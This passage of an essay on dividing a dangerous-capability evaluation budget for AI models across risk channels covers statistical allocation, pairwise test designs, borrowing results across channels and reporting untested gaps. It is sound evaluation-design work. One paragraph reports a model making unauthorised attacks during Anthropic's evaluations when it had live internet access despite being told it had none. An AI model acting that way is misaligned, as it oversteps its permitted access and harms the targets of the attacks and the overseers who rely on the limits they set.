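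When a run in channel h costs c(h), the rule becomes N(h) × S(h) / √c(h). If a biology run costs 100 times as much as a cyber run and the two channels are otherwise alike, biology gets a tenth as many runs but ten times as much money.

For pass-or-fail tasks with a success rate of *p*, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at a success rate of 50%, 0.3 at 10% and about 0.1 at 1%. Suppose an evaluator has 600 runs for five channels of equal size and cost, and expects success rates of 50% in cyber, 10% in biology and 1% in each of the other three. Neyman allocation would assign 273 runs to cyber, 164 to biology and about 54 to each of the others.

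Neyman's formula gives the best estimate of the model's average score, but a release decision depends on whether any channel is dangerous. A model that succeeds at half of its cyber tasks has probably crossed the threshold already, so measuring that rate more precisely may change nothing. The formula assigns the fewest runs to the three channels with very low expected rates, although an unexpected success there could change the decision. Evaluators who use the formula therefore need to change its objective from estimating the average to detecting whether any channel is dangerous.

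The rule also needs the standard deviations, which nobody knows before testing. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that auditors therefore can't directly carry out oracle Neyman allocation, which assumes that the standard deviations are known. To divide repeated queries among the questions in a test, *Position* (2025) proposes running a small pilot on every question, estimating the standard deviations, and using them to allocate the remaining budget.

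Small pilots are risky when successes are rare. A channel with a true success rate of 5% will produce ten failures in ten pilot runs about 60% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula assigns no further runs to the channel. Morikawa and colleagues found that methods that relied entirely on the pilot could have errors more than ten times as large as the ideal allocation's. Their own method accounts for the pilot's uncertainty. It repeatedly draws a plausible standard deviation for each stratum (here, each channel) and gives the next run to the stratum where it would help most if those values were correct. A stratum with few results has a wide range of plausible standard deviations, so it keeps getting some runs.

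Other papers use simpler protections. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets a minimum for both the estimated variance and the number of samples per stratum. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the standard deviations from a smaller model and adds 0.75 to each. Since the estimates can't exceed 0.5, the most uncertain stratum gets at most five thirds as many labels per item as the most predictable one. This allocation, together with the paper's way of grouping the questions, still saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget compared with simple random sampling.

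In a test on real data, Morikawa and colleagues reduced the mean squared error by only about 7% to 14% compared with giving every stratum the same number of samples. An evaluator who can't estimate the standard deviations therefore may not lose much by starting with an equal split.

### Where to spend the rest

Strata in a poll have known sizes, but nobody has a census of possible attacks from which to count the share that belongs to cyber. Evaluators can use severity as the weight instead. They can also replace the standard deviation with the chance that the model is dangerous in the channel, given the results so far. A simple rule is to give the next test to the channel with the highest value of

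severity × chance of danger × sensitivity of the test / cost of the test.

This is the amount of hidden harm that the next test can be expected to reveal for each unit of money.

Suppose biology has a severity of 10 and the other four channels each have a severity of 1. Each channel has a 10% chance of danger, and every test has the same cost and a sensitivity of 80%. Biology comes first. After a clean result its chance of danger is 2.2%, and 10 × 2.2% is still more than 1 × 10%, so under the rule biology gets another test. After two clean results the chance is about 0.4%, and the next test goes to one of the other channels. This calculation assumes that the second biology test doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If it repeats the same questions with the same prompts, it adds almost no information, and money should go to the other channels sooner.

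The rule favours depth at first and breadth later only because of the numbers used in it. Someone who gave manipulation a severity of 0.1 would hardly ever test it. Experts can easily be wrong by a factor of ten about harms that have never happened. The minimum sample protects against such mistakes in judging severity and probability, so it should not depend on those estimates.

The best split also depends on whether channels tend to become dangerous together. If cyber and automated AI research usually do, finding no dangerous capability in one should lower the estimated chance of danger in the other, which frees money to test a channel that has less in common with them.

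### Testing pairs of conditions

Each channel also has conditions that may affect the result. For example, five domains, three levels of user skill, three sets of tools and two languages make 90 combinations. If evaluators divided 600 runs evenly among them, each combination would get six or seven, and no successes in those runs would rule out only success rates above 35% to 39%.

Software testers have the same problem with programs that must work on many kinds of computer. They usually use *pairwise testing*, in which every possible pair of settings occurs in at least one test. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes an application that must run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database, and shows that ten tests are enough to include every pair.

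Fifteen tests are enough for the 90 combinations above. The table shows one way to arrange them, using an example set of domains. Each cell is one test.

| Domain | Novice | Trained user | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Chat only, English | Web search, Spanish | Agent tools, English |
| Chemistry | Web search, Spanish | Agent tools, English | Chat only, Spanish |
| Cyber | Agent tools, Spanish | Chat only, English | Web search, English |
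| Manipulation | Chat only, Spanish | Web search, English | Agent tools, Spanish |
| Radiological | Web search, English | Agent tools, Spanish | Chat only, English |

The 15 tests combine every domain with every skill level, every set of tools and both languages, and they also cover every other pair of settings. Fewer tests wouldn't be enough, because there are 15 pairs of domain and skill level and each test can include only one. With 600 runs, each test gets 40, which is enough to rule out success rates above about 7%.

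This design can miss a danger that needs three settings at once. The table includes biology with a novice, biology with agent tools, and a novice with agent tools, but never all three together. It covers only 15 of the 45 combinations of domain, skill and tools. Covering all 45 takes 45 tests, half the full number.

The evidence on how often that matters comes from ordinary software. In one NASA application, a single setting was enough to trigger 67% of failures. Tests of all pairs would have caught 93% of failures, and tests of all triples 98%. But NIST warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more, and considers it insufficient for critical systems. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, the great majority of known software faults involve three or fewer settings, and none of the thousands of failure reports involved more than six.

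AI models may not follow this pattern. A software fault usually appears every time the right settings occur together, but a model may succeed only once in fifty attempts under the same conditions. One run per cell would therefore be far too few. Some known problems also involve more than two conditions. The unauthorised attacks during Anthropic's evaluations happened when a model had a hacking task, had a live internet connection and had been told in its prompt that there was no connection. A pairwise design that included all three settings could still have missed the combination.

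Evaluators can sometimes avoid testing every combination of conditions by starting with the most dangerous one. If a model fails with every tool available and its safeguards switched off, it will probably fail with less help. This works less well for user skill, since the group that gains the most from a model might be novices in one domain and experts in another. When the effect of a condition is unclear, it makes sense to test conditions in pairs, then add any larger combinations specified in the threat model.

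### Using results from other channels

A minimum sample of 20 or 50 runs gives a rough estimate for a channel. Statistical methods can make this estimate more precise by using results from other channels, if the channels follow a common pattern.

Suppose a model's results in other channels predict a cyber score of 40, give or take 10, and a short cyber test gives a score of 60, also give or take 10. If the two errors are independent, the best combined estimate is 50, give or take 7, which reduces the uncertainty as much as doubling the length of the cyber test would. But if the developer has trained this model heavily on hacking, the prediction from other channels is wrong, and the combined estimate is only 10 points above it when the test score was 20 points above.

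Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, describe a way to decide how much the estimates for one subject should borrow from results in the others. Their method estimates each model's ability in each subject, along with a general ability, and adds a penalty when the abilities in a subject differ from the general ones. With no penalty, each subject is estimated separately, and short tests give noisy estimates. An unlimited penalty makes the estimates steady but forces every subject to rank the models identically, which biases the estimates wherever a subject really differs. The researchers choose the strength of the penalty by checking how well each setting predicts held-out answers.

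They applied this to 4,272 models and 13,232 MMLU questions in 56 subjects. Each subject had between 91 and 1,534 questions, so borrowing could help the shorter tests most. The median correlation between subjects was 0.916. For most subjects, the ranking of models was nearly the same as the general ranking. The rank correlation was 0.981 for both virology and computer security, and 0.964 for college chemistry.

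These figures probably overstate how well borrowing would work for new flagship models in dangerous channels. About 98% of the models were community-made variants, mostly of a few original models, and the median size was seven billion parameters. The questions, including those on virology, were also ordinary exam questions.

General ability matched model rankings more closely in some subjects than in others, with a rank correlation of 0.847 for machine learning but only 0.442 for college mathematics. When the researchers forced all subjects to share one ranking, 271 models ranked more than 1,000 places lower than under the researchers' own method. Many of those that fell furthest had done unusually well on questions that didn't fit the common ranking.

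Even the more flexible method gave no weight to 19.6% of the questions when it estimated ability. Generally stronger models tended to do slightly worse on these questions, which were especially common in virology, college chemistry and a few other subjects. Some of the questions may be faulty. But a model with an unusual dangerous skill might stand out on such questions, and its correct answers would not raise its estimated ability. For safety purposes, evaluators should look at the raw successes as well as the adjusted score.

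Another approach is to rate how much of each ability a task demands. ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) does this on 18 scales, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of different sciences, using a rubric that experts wrote for each one. A model's results on many rated tasks show how its success falls as each demand rises, and evaluators can use this profile to predict whether the model will succeed at a new task.

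In a summary of their 2026 *Nature* paper, the ADeLe Team report how accurately their method predicted which tasks each of 15 models would solve. They measured accuracy as the chance that the method gives a higher probability of success to a task the model solved than to one it failed, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On kinds of task the method had not seen, accuracy averaged 0.80, ranging from 0.73 for a small Llama model to 0.85 for GPT-4o. The average for new examples of familiar tasks was only slightly higher, at 0.82.

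ADeLe could help with a channel that has no results yet. Before building an expensive simulated network, evaluators could write ten lateral-movement tasks, rate their demands, and predict which ones a model would solve. A general index can't do this for a test that has no results. Someone still has to think of the channel and describe its tasks. An accuracy of 0.80 is useful for choosing what to test but too low to rule out a dangerous capability.

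The ADeLe Team also give a reason to distrust factor analysis of past results. If all the models of one generation have an ability, or all lack it, it causes no differences among their scores and can't show up as a factor. A new dangerous skill would therefore not appear in the correlations until some models had acquired it. Fixed scales avoid this problem, although the first version of ADeLe dates from March 2025 and its developers say it needs updating for more powerful models and agents.

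Both methods can fail when a channel departs from the general pattern. In Xie and colleagues' method, a short test in that channel may count for too little against the other results. In ADeLe, the decisive skill may be narrower than any of the 18 scales. For example, if a developer removes pathogen knowledge from a model, a profile based on natural science in general could overstate the danger in biology. If the model gets extra training in a hazardous skill, the profile could understate the danger.

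The minimum sample provides a check on both methods. If the predicted success rate is 5% and the model succeeds in 10 of 50 independent runs, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and evaluators should trust the direct result. They should be more careful when the predicted rate is 20% and the model fails all 50 runs, because the results don't show why it failed. Evaluators can use borrowed results to decide what to test next and to make an estimate more precise, but they shouldn't use them to dismiss successes in a dangerous task.

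### Following warning signs and publishing the gaps

Evaluators can hold back part of the budget until they have seen some results, so that they can test further in the channels that turn out to matter. They can decide in advance what will trigger its use, such as a single success in a severe channel or a result well above the prediction. Gekker and colleagues caution that changing a test suite in response to a model's performance can make it inconsistent or unreliable. Writing down the triggers beforehand helps evaluators compare models and makes an awkward result harder to ignore.

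Near misses should also count. A model that completes nine tenths of an attack and fails at the last step scores zero, as does one that never started, and the bound calculated from a run of failures is the same for both. Gekker and colleagues recommend building several checkpoints into a task to show partial progress. If a model often reaches the last checkpoint, slightly better prompts or a little human help might enable it to finish, and deeper tests should try both.

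The follow-up should use new tasks, in case the model succeeded because of a flaw in the original one. Testing many channels will produce some false alarms, and a short second round is a much cheaper way to check them than a laboratory trial. OpenAI already uses automated tests to decide when to consider deep dives. The main difference here is that every listed channel gets enough runs to trigger one.

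The published report should let readers judge how strong the evidence is behind each finding of no dangerous capability. For chemistry, it could say that the model failed all 40 attempts at 20 tasks, in English and with web search. It could add that this rules out success rates above 7% if the attempts were independent, or above 14% if the two attempts at each task always had the same result. It should also say that nobody tested the model with chemical design software or with expert users, and whether the reason was cost, secrecy or a judgement that the risk was low.

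Channels with no runs belong in the same table, with the evaluators' estimate of severity and the chance of danger they assumed. Outsiders could then dispute a severity estimate that left a channel with only the minimum sample. A detailed list of gaps might help someone looking for an unguarded use of the model, so developers may have to give the full version to a regulator or an outside reviewer and publish a less detailed one. Even the published version should name every untested channel.
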